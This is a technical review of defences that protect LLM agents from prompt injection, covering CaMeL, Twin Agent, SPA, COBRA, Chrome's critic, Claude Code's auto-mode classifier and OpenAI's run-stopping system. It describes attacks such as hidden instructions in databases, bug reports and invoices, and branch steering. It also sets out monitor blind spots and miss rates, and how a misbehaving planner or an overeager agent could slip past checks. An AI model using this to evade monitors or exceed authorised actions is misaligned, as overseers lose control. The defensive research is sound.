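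This search can enforce rules about a whole task, such as "every ticket that the agent opens must eventually be closed". A policy that checks one tool call at a time has no natural way to express such a rule. However, CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs because it treats every loop as if it could run any number of times.

These designs also take more time and money. In its developers' tests, ACE cost between 1 and 55 US cents per request and took 11 to 48 seconds, mostly to match tools and start containers. Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls.

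### When one protected agent instructs another

Companies increasingly use a coordinating agent that assigns tasks to specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues, including one of CaMeL's original designers, asked whether this arrangement is safe if every agent runs CaMeL. They built a system with a coordinator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends messages, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The user asked it to send a colleague a summary of the job applicants. An instruction hidden in the database made the system also email the applicants' details to an outsider.

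Each agent had followed its own rules. The database agent and the coordinator handled the hidden instruction as untrusted data, and neither planner saw it. The coordinator's program then placed the summary inside the request it sent to the messaging agent, and the label marking the text as untrusted was lost in the transfer. The messaging agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's words, so its planner read the hidden instruction as a trusted command.

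The researchers had switched off all the policies, and a rule about who may receive applicants' data could have stopped the email. But the failure shows that the first half of CaMeL's protection, separating the plan from the data, does not automatically extend to a group of agents. OpenSSH's username flaw arose in a similar way, when a process accepted a value from the other side of a boundary without confirming that it matched the one the process had already checked.

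Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for instructions that a planner wrote from trusted information and one for outside values that the receiving planner can use by name but not read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with the repair, but the drop was modest for the strongest of the five models tested.

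The researchers had already built an attack that worked against the separately protected agents, so these agents are less safe than the 0.2% figure suggests. Results on a standard set of attacks are weak evidence of how well a system resists an attack designed for it.

### A planner that itself behaves badly

None of these designs is meant to contain a planner that misbehaves on its own. Wu and colleagues assume the model is trustworthy when it reads only trusted text. Costa and colleagues treat the model as trusted, and the first planner is the most trusted component in ACE. Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude alignment failures.

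The labels can even help a bad planner, because CaMeLoT treats anything the planner writes directly into the program as trusted. If the planner for Bob's document wrote in an address of its own choosing, that address would have a more trusted label than the real one from the notes, and a rule that checks only where the address came from would allow it.

A rule about permitted readers still helps, because it compares the recipient with the document regardless of who chose them. Costa and colleagues show that if a system enforces only the rule that actions must be trusted, it treats every disclosure the planner decides on in a trusted conversation as intentional. That is reasonable when the planner faithfully represents the user, but it lets a misbehaving planner send out anything.

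Keeping the planner away from the data restricts it somewhat. CaMeL's planner has to write any harmful steps before it has seen any documents, and a person or a program can inspect those steps before they run. The planner can still write branches for likely document contents. The two leaks that Garby and colleagues describe would also be more useful to a harmful planner than to an outsider.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test closer to this case. The test inserts the attacks' tool calls directly into AgentDojo runs with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, as if the attacker fully controlled the model, so the defence gets no credit when the model would have ignored the malicious text. Some attacks fail even without a defence because the agent has not yet fetched the data they need. The inserted calls also come from the benchmark's fixed list, whereas a planner with its own objective could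 look for actions that the policies allow.

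## How much may the untrusted side tell the planner?

Many useful jobs require a planner to learn something from outside text, and whatever it learns gives an outsider some influence over it. Some designs let through only numbers and choices from a list, while others allow a hint of about 100 characters. Numbers and fixed choices can't carry a written instruction, but a bug-fixing agent restricted to them succeeded about a third less often than it did without the restriction. A similar agent limited to short hints succeeded almost as often as an unrestricted one, but the safety of hints depends on how well current models resist short attacks. With either design, one false answer can do serious damage if the planner acts on it.

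### Fixing a bug without reading the report

In the Dual LLM pattern, a planner can have an email summarised without reading it, because its next step doesn't depend on the summary's content. In debugging, however, the bug report determines which file to open, and what the agent finds there determines what it tries next. Anyone can file a report on a public software project, so an attacker can easily put an instruction in one. But Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* that a planner that can't see the report has to guess what is wrong, in a project that may contain thousands of files.

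Hu and colleagues, who designed Twin Agent, tested agents on 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. An ordinary agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of them. When the researchers split the agent in two and let nothing pass from the half that read the bug report to the half that acted, it fixed none.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the same point in theoretical terms. Noninterference would require untrusted content to have no effect on what the agent does, which is too strict for a useful agent. The paper instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one would also leak. The paper proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent meets this standard if it permanently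 loses the tools an injection could use as soon as it reads anything untrusted. Under that rule, a bug-fixing agent would probably lose the ability to edit files when it read the untrusted content it needed to decide what to edit.

### Numbers and choices, but no text

Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model send the planner four types of value:

- a whole number;
- a decimal number;
- yes or no;
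- a choice from a list that the developer wrote in advance.

The permitted types exclude free text because it could contain an instruction that the planner follows. A single number can't express an instruction, and neither can an item chosen from a list the developer has vetted. The quarantined model can send several values together, but the developer limits how many, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a message. Software enforces the format, so a hijacked quarantined model can return a wrong number but can't return free text. Messages from the planner to the quarantined model need no limit, because the quarantined model can't take any actions.

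Jacob and colleagues built three agents that have to base decisions on what strangers write:

- **Shopping.** An attacker can post a product review. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner sees the median of each score and the number of reviews, so one malicious review among many usually has little effect.
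- **Scheduling.** The agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of one-hour slots. A separate model, isolated from the one that read the messages, writes the replies.
- **Bug fixing.** The quarantined model investigates the bug and returns its type, the likely size of the repair and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each place consists of a file number, two line numbers and a role, such as "test region". A second model, which sees these values but not the bug report, explores a clean copy of the code and writes three repair plans in ordinary language. A judge that has read the bug report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.

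| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and scheduling agents lost nothing, because a few numbers or time slots contain most of what the planner needs. The bug-fixing agent lost 23 percentage points, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of natural language in real bug reports. A line number can show where the problem is, but not what the program should do instead. Finding a suitable set of values for bug reports also took considerable testing, which a developer would have to repeat for each new kind of task.

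The design does not stop an attacker from deceiving the planner. For example, an attacker could make the quarantined model point to the wrong file, and the planner would waste time there. Jacob and colleagues treat deception as a separate problem from prompt injection.

The scheduling agent may also let untrusted text reach the planner through the calendar. The quarantined model writes a description of the meeting, and ordinary code copies it into the user's calendar without showing it to the planner. But the planner can read the calendar, so when it arranges the next meeting, it could read text that a stranger influenced, unless the system records where the description came from. The experiments did not test this because they arranged one meeting at a time.

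### How many bits an answer can carry

In information theory, a message chosen from N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, which limits what an outsider can communicate through an answer. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this limit to agents by using ordinary code to convert the model's output into one of a fixed set of values. Later processing can't add information, so the limit holds for everything downstream.

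| Message | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A choice among eight | 8 | 3 bits |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| A hint of 100 printable characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |
| A hint of 200 printable characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 bits |

An ordinary keyboard produces 95 printable characters, counting the space. Each carries up to log₂ 95, or about 6.57 bits, so 100 of them carry up to 657 bits. Real sentences carry much less, because most strings of characters mean nothing. A missing answer counts as another possible value, so a yes-or-no question that can go unanswered has three outcomes, which carry up to 1.6 bits.

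The information in repeated answers adds up. Ten yes-or-no answers carry up to 10 bits, enough to pick one of 1,024 options, and 657 such answers could carry as much as one 100-character hint. An agent that receives a hint of that length at each of 40 steps could receive 26,280 bits, or 4,000 characters, which is more than a page of text. To limit the total, a developer has to limit both the number of messages and their size.

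The four types do not limit capacity by themselves, since a whole number with 198 digits can carry as much information as a 100-character hint. They protect the planner mainly because it does not treat a number as an instruction. A fixed range, such as 0 to 10, also keeps the capacity small. If the bug-fixing agent's project has 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each, one suspicious place takes 12 bits for the file, 20 for the two line numbers and 3 for one of eight roles. Five places, the type of bug and the size of the repair take about 182 bits in total, a little over a quarter of what one hint can carry.

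Measurements of this kind predate language models. In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider call the amount of untrusted information that reaches a trusted output "contamination". They describe it as the counterpart of a leak, in which secret information reaches a public output.

### How Twin Agent passes hints

Twin Agent allows free text but keeps it short. It has an Explore Agent, which reads everything but can't take privileged actions, and a Safe Agent, which acts but can't read the untrusted text. When the task is to fix a bug, each step goes as follows:

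1. Both agents see the code and a record of what the Safe Agent has done so far. Only the Explore Agent sees the bug report.
2. The Explore Agent works out what it would do next. If the Safe Agent needs a fact from the report to make the same choice, the Explore Agent writes a hint. Otherwise, it sends nothing.
3. Software cuts off or blocks any hint over 100 characters. A separate model then checks the hint for signs of prompt injection and removes it if it looks suspicious.
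4. The Safe Agent reads the hint, along with a warning not to treat it as an instruction, and runs a command.
5. The result joins the shared record, and the next step begins.

The idea comes from video compression, which stores only how each frame differs from what the decoder can already predict. The two agents share most of their information, so the Explore Agent only has to supply the fact that matters for the next step, rather than summarise the whole report.

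Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent on bug fixing, the AgentDojo benchmark, and 60 customer-management and finance tasks from the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark. The attacks in these tests were not designed to defeat Twin Agent.

| Benchmark and model | Hint limit | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, Twin Agent | Successful attacks, ordinary agent | Successful attacks, Twin Agent |
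|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | 100 characters | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 characters | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 100 characters | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 characters | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

Twin Agent completed about as many tasks as the ordinary agent on every benchmark. The AgentDojo average combines a drop in Slack, from 90.5% to 66.7% of tasks completed, with gains in the other three settings. On DecodingTrust-Agent, two of the 60 attacks succeeded (3.3%).

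Two bug-fixing tests allow a rough comparison between short hints and the design that allows only numbers and choices. Both used GPT-5.2 on bugs from SWE-bench Lite, although the selected bugs and the underlying agents differed. Allowing only numbers and choices reduced the success rate by 23 points, while allowing short hints did not reduce it. Even a few words about what the program should do seem to help a planner a lot.

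Hu and colleagues also varied the hint limit from 50 to 200 characters and tried removing it. As hints got longer, the agent fixed more bugs, but attacks also succeeded more often. They measured usefulness on only 20 bugs, which is enough to show the direction of the trade-off but not to find the best length. With a limit of 50 or 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

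### The bet that short attacks fail

Twin Agent's security depends on the assumption that short injections rarely succeed against strong models. Hu and colleagues observed that attacks on the latest models tend to need long text that eventually persuades the model. To succeed against Twin Agent, an attacker would need a short text that gets past the detector and persuades the Safe Agent.

The researchers tested this assumption with attacks designed for Twin Agent. An automated search with access to the detector's instructions repeatedly rewrote malicious hints to make them more effective. None of the 20 best hints made the Safe Agent take the harmful action in its next step. The researchers also attacked the Explore Agent and made it forward their chosen text every time. When they combined the two attacks and let the agent work through whole tasks, they found a risk that the single-step test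 had missed. The Safe Agent took the harmful action in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%).

In 57 of the tasks, at least one malicious hint got past the detector. The Safe Agent usually checked the hint against the code and went on to find the real bug, but in 11 of these tasks it eventually took the harmful action. Hu and colleagues reran those 11 tasks five times each, and the attack failed all 55 times. The failures therefore look random, but an attacker could still succeed by trying repeatedly. If an attacker filed 50 malicious reports, each with an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is about 91%.

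These results support the assumption but don't prove it. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible hints of 100 characters, so finding no reliable attack among a few thousand is only weak evidence that a better search would fail too. The assumption is also about particular models at a particular time. A new kind of attack, or a switch to a model that is easier to fool, could make the design unsafe without any change to its code. By contrast, a planner that receives only a score from 0 to 10 is safe from written instructions however skilled the attacker is, as long as the software enforces the range.

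The tests also left out two important cases. The first is an attack that spreads its message over several hints, which Hu and colleagues did not build because it would have taken too many resources. Forty short hints can hold as much text as one long injection, so the limit on each hint may give less protection over a long task. The second is a false description of the bug itself. Both harmful actions in the tests, writing a code to a file and deleting a file, had nothing to do with the bug, and a detector has a reasonable chance of noticing that. It would have more trouble with a false description of the bug, which would look like any other hint. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Twin Agent provides "no formal guarantees" and that stronger attacks might defeat it.

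### Keeping results for the next request

An agent that remembers earlier work can pass untrusted text to its planner days after first reading it. Girrens and Wang, who designed SPA, give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details. An attacker has put their own account number and an instruction in the invoice. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. If the planner reads the stored invoice, it may follow the attacker's instruction. Even if it doesn't, it may send the money to the attacker's account.

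As in CaMeL, SPA's planner writes a complete program before any tool runs. For each step that produces a result, it also writes a note on what the result will represent, such as "details of the Acme invoice". The system stores the result and the note separately. When handling a later request, the planner sees the note, the format of the result and the request that produced it, but not the account number or anything else in the invoice. An attacker can't alter the note, because the planner wrote it before the agent fetched the invoice.

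The program can still use the stored invoice, which keeps its original secrecy and trust labels. Before the program runs, ordinary code follows these labels through every step and combines them much as FIDES does. It also counts the label of any condition that decides whether a step runs, so an untrusted yes-or-no answer makes everything that depends on it untrusted. If the program breaks a rule, SPA ends the request. The planner gets no explanation and no second attempt, so it can't keep adjusting an unsafe program until it passes.

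To test this, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and ran 949 attacks on each version of the system.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Successive requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
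| Successive requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The notes let later programs retrieve an available earlier result 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% of the time with them. With label checks off, letting later planners also read the stored contents raised the share of completed tasks only from 62.5% to 65.9%. Planners apparently need notes on what they have stored much more than the contents themselves.

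The label checks caused most of the performance loss. They stopped about half of the single-request runs, usually because the program passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input. Tuesday's payment would fail for the same reason even if the invoice were legitimate. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each piece of data a tool receives, or letting an explicit check raise a value's trust level.

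The attack results are weaker evidence about security over time. Few attacks succeeded even without label checks, because the planner never read the malicious text. The attack also targeted ordinary tool results and rarely tested whether a stored instruction could cause harm later. Even when planners could read the stored contents, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang call for attacks designed for agents with memory.

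### One wrong "yes" can approve a payment

Capacity measures how many different messages an outsider can send, but not how much harm each can do. Suppose a planner asks the quarantined model whether an invoice matches an order, and pays if the answer is yes. Whoever sent the invoice may be able to influence that answer, which carries only 1 bit but is enough to release the whole payment. By contrast, a 657-bit hint about a bug might only waste the agent's time.

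FIDES can let a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text affect an important action, which Costa and colleagues justify on the grounds that the outsider's influence is limited to one bit. This is reasonable if the user would accept either outcome, such as adding a meeting to the calendar or leaving it out, but it is a poor rule for payments. Bernstein's example of the confined address-lookup helper had the same problem, since the helper could do harm because the browser relied on its answer. Even the simplest answer can be false, although ConfFuzz found that complicated data tends to make an interface more dangerous.

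*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a branch for each situation it expects. One model describes the screen, and another answers yes or no to a question such as whether a cookie banner is visible. Ordinary code then follows the matching branch. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

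A malicious web page can't add a step to such a plan, but it can send the agent down the wrong branch by misleading the models that interpret the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model to confirm the first one's output, but they designed attacks that exposed weaknesses in both checks.

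*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a fix called COBRA, which limits what each branch can do. Before reading any web page, the planner decides which sites and tools each branch may use and which values it may send. Ordinary code checks every outgoing web request and tool call against those limits, and a branch's permissions end when the agent leaves it. If a task needs a sensitive value, such as an account number, and no authorised source can supply it, COBRA asks the user before starting.

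Zingrillo and colleagues tested 101 tasks, including bank transfers and changes to medication doses. Branch steering succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent, 89.5% against one with a separate planner and quarantined model, and none against COBRA. COBRA completed 97% as many ordinary tasks as the second agent. The scoring favours COBRA somewhat, because an attack counted as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits on that branch, which COBRA is designed to enforce. The scoring would therefore miss a wrong action that stayed within those limits.

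For the invoice, the planner could limit the payment branch to the supplier's known account and to no more than the amount of the order. A false "yes" could then result in the supplier being paid for goods that never arrived, but not in money going to another account.

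## What should a trusted AI monitor read, and what may it decide?

An AI monitor that reads everything an agent has read will also read any malicious text, while a monitor that reads very little may lack the facts to judge the agent's actions. Suppose a user tells an agent only to pay this month's bills, and the agent proposes to pay $900 into an account. The invoice would show where the sender wants the money to go, but the sender could be an attacker, and the invoice could contain an instruction aimed at the monitor.

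Google and Anthropic both limit what the monitors in their agents can read. The monitor receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the outside text that the agent has read. Anthropic's error rates suggest that such a monitor catches most dangerous actions but misses too many to be the only safeguard. Anthropic's monitor improved when it was given more facts about the agent's surroundings.

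### Chrome's critic does not see the page

The planner in Chrome's AI agent is untrusted because it is a Gemini model that reads web pages to decide what to do next, and text on a page can mislead it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the planner proposes. The critic vetoes any action that doesn't serve the user's stated goal and sends the planner feedback so that it can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

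The critic sees only metadata about the proposed action, not unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot influence it directly. It has less context than the planner, but Parker points out that it has a simpler job, because it only approves or rejects the action.

A page can still influence what the critic sees by hijacking the planner, which reads the page and chooses the action. How much this matters depends on what the metadata contains, which Parker does not list. There would be little room for a misleading message if the metadata held only a website's address and the type of action, but a lot if it included a description written by the planner.

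Google also limits which websites the agent can use. An agent that moves freely between a user's logged-in accounts could carry data from one site to another, which would undo much of what Site Isolation achieved. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins. The agent can read from all of these, but can click and type on only some of them. Content from any other origin, such as an advert embedded in a page, does not reach the model. Google's first version implemented only part of this design, tracking just the origins where the agent may act.

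The gating function receives no web content either. When the planner requests a new origin, a variant of the critic judges whether the site is relevant, so this boundary depends partly on a model. Other checks use fixed rules. Code limits model-generated web addresses to known public ones, because an address can carry private data. A list of sensitive sites, such as banks, determines when the agent must ask the user before continuing.

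Parker gives no error rates for the critic, so outsiders can't tell how often it approves a harmful action or blocks a harmless one. Google does test the agent with automated attacks and uses the success rates to guide its changes. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the same narrow view eight months later, also without error rates.

### What Claude Code's classifier reads

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces most of the user's approvals with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as the commands it wants to run. Anthropic removes two other kinds of text:

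- **The agent's own messages.** An agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had already approved the action.
- **Results from tools.** Web pages, files and command output are where an outsider's text enters the session. The classifier rarely needs them. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger, sending them is wrong whatever prompted it.

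The narrow view hides some useful facts. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. When the classifier could read the agent's messages and tool results, it caught fewer actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. The test cases came from real sessions in which the agent was overeager, so the extra text hurt detection even without an attacker. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

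Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code always lets the agent read and search files. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because people can review those changes later. Users and administrators can write fixed rules that refuse an action or ask for approval before the classifier runs. The classifier handles most of the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

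The classifier has more than 20 default rules for blocking actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside and turning off logs. It has to judge what a command would do, including what any script it runs would do. It treats any action the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The classifier is designed never to approve these, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

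When one agent delegates a task to another, the second receives the instruction as though a user had written it, so everything it does could look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handover, while it can still see the user's own words, and can refuse it. A hidden instruction passed between two CaMeL agents because their system had no such check. The classifier also reviews the second agent's actions once that agent finishes, but can then only add a warning.

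### How often is the classifier wrong?

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the model reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured both stages:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
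| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed nearly all the false alarms, but it roughly tripled the share of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic accepted this because it designed auto mode for people who would otherwise turn off the checks to avoid interruptions.

The 17% figure represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Showing the classifier more of the session probably wouldn't fix this, because the user's words were already in its input and didn't make clear what the user meant. The classifier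 is also a Claude model, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the agent.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much less favourable outside test, which used 128 ambiguous scenarios and found a miss rate of 81%. Many of the risky actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier, so part of the failure came from the choice of what to check. Missing checks were also the most common cause of the Site Isolation bypasses.

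People may be worse than the classifier at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But ordinary users approve 97% of prompts, which suggests that many aren't reading closely either.

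Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone, because the testers refused only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People seem to pay more attention to one large decision than to a long series of small ones, though some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than safety.

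Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence that the classifier blocks attacks, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks.

### More facts, but not from the agent

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to find the classifier's weaknesses. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those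 the old version had caught.

A monitor can therefore gain useful facts without reading the text that Anthropic removed. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one may be a leak, and the monitor can find out whether the repository is public without relying on the agent's description. Chrome's browser process similarly checks a renderer's request against its own record. For the $900 payment, a company's list of supplier accounts would be more useful than the invoice, and the invoice's sender can't write an instruction into that list.

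Somebody has to maintain such records. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in, and Anthropic asks administrators to list any other repositories and websites their organisation trusts. A mistaken entry would make the classifier approve the wrong destination.

Some dangers don't show up in a single action or in any record. OpenAI found that when an agent works for hours or days, checking one action at a time isn't enough to track what the agent is trying to achieve over the whole run. For example, an agent could delete every copy of a backup over an afternoon, even though each deletion may look routine by itself.

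OpenAI lets the monitors of its research models read much more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators read the kind of text that Anthropic keeps from its classifier, so a model's explanations could mislead them.

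A system can use both a monitor that reads untrusted text and one that doesn't, if it gives them different powers. In Claude Code, a probe checks tool results for prompt injection before the agent reads them, but it can only add a warning. A separate classifier can block actions but never sees the tool results. An attacker who fools the probe therefore gains no permission and still has to get a harmful action past the classifier. Monitors that read a model's reasoning could likewise be allowed to raise an alarm or pause a run, but not to overrule a refusal.

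### Leaving the decision to fixed rules

A monitor made of ordinary code can't be persuaded by what it reads. Bhattarai and Vu call the checking code in their design a command gate. An untrusted model, the "planner", reads the documents. A separate "worker" carries out the actions the gate allows and receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields, never the raw documents.

They give examples of rules for a research assistant:

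- An email may not contain confidential data unless a separate, logged step has released that data.
- If the agent's latest input is untrusted, it may not read confidential files without the user's confirmation.
- The agent may not copy one user's information into memory that other users share.

A programmer has to anticipate each situation. Bhattarai and Vu take seriously the objection that this is too hard, and they recommend cautious rules that will sometimes block legitimate work. They aim for no forbidden actions in tests, fewer than 5% of harmless actions blocked, and less than a 10% drop in completed tasks, but they report no measurements.

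### Separation of duties

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and tested a similar system based on an old rule from accounting. The person who proposes a payment should not also approve it. The system has four parts:

- an untrusted planner, which drafts an action;
- a policy gate, which uses fixed rules to allow the action, refuse it or ask a person;
- an executor, which carries out approved actions;
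- an auditor, which later reviews a log of what happened.

The agent can describe an action in a fixed format that names the type of operation and the files involved, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a shell command. The gate also accepts ordinary shell commands, which are more flexible but easier to disguise.

An approval covers the exact contents of the file that the executor will run, and it works only once. Jing added both restrictions after testing earlier versions. One checked the description of an action but not the file, so an attacker could change the file after approval. Another accepted the same approval more than once. As with OpenSSH's duplicate username, the system approved one thing and acted on another. The tests found four defects that Jing had missed in design reviews. One made the system refuse legitimate requests, which looked like extra caution.

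Jing then measured how many of 117 disguised dangerous commands would get through:

| Configuration | Commands that got through |
|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% |
| Rules that check the text of a command | 43.6% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% |
| Full design with a sandbox | 7.7% |

The last improvement came entirely from the operating system's sandbox, which confines the agent to certain folders. Without the sandbox, nearly a third of the commands would have got through even with the full set of rules. Checking the file's contents made no difference to these attacks, but it raised the block rate for tampering after approval from 61.3% to 90.3%.

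The 7.7% figure is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, and five of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect (7.6%), but none of these was among the five that had taken effect in the simulation. The simulation treated any sandbox that blocks changes to files outside the agent's folder as also blocking their deletion, which was not always true. Jing wrote both the system and the tests, and ran everything on one computer.

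The protected system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks, more than twice the limit that Bhattarai and Vu proposed. The gate had approved all six of these tasks, but the sandbox blocked them because its list of permitted folders didn't match the gate's. A developer could avoid many of these refusals by using the same list for both.

To see whether a model could do the gate's job, Jing told three models to require approval before any dangerous action and asked each to judge 150 cases five times. Even with the randomness setting at zero, a model gave consistent answers across its five attempts in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. Testing a model once per case therefore poorly predicts how it will decide next time, whereas the gate's code always gives the same answer to the same request.

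Jing reports that the models permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. The scoring is harsh because it counts a request for approval as permission, assuming the agent would approve its own request. The models would score better in a system where a person reviewed those requests. But Jing cites a warning that agents may be able to approve each other's requests, in which case the privileges would be separated in the design but not in practice.

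### Who can act, and who can stop a run?

A monitor can judge actions without having the power to carry them out. In Jing's system, the executor carries them out. In Chrome, the browser's password manager signs in to websites after the user agrees, and the model has no direct access to the passwords. An attacker who hijacks a monitor that holds no credentials can make it approve a bad request but can't use it to send a payment directly. OpenSSH's monitor process lacks this protection because it both checks requests and carries them out.

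Limits on the agent's own access still matter when the monitor is wrong. Berschadski explains that an agent in the business version of Chrome cannot access or export data unless its user is allowed to. This prevents the agent from giving an employee extra access, but it falls short of least privilege because most tasks need only a fraction of what the employee can access.

The power to refuse one action is also different from the power to end a run. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and can look for a safer alternative. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

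OpenSSH's monitor process can terminate after a single invalid request because a working child process never sends one. Claude Code's classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so if errors are independent, a session with 500 checked actions has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Ending the session at every block would make long tasks impractical. But continuing after a block gives an agent that is set on a harmful action more tries. If the classifier missed 17% of such attempts and each attempt were independent, the agent would have a 43% chance of success within three tries. The attempts would probably resemble each other, so the true chance is likely lower.

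OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model jobs across the company's research computers and can stop whole runs. The system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for models from training to public release.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, explains the steps:

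1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a possible problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
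4. If it doesn't, the software refuses, and the model can't continue.

The shutdown therefore doesn't require any action by the job. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten the delay.

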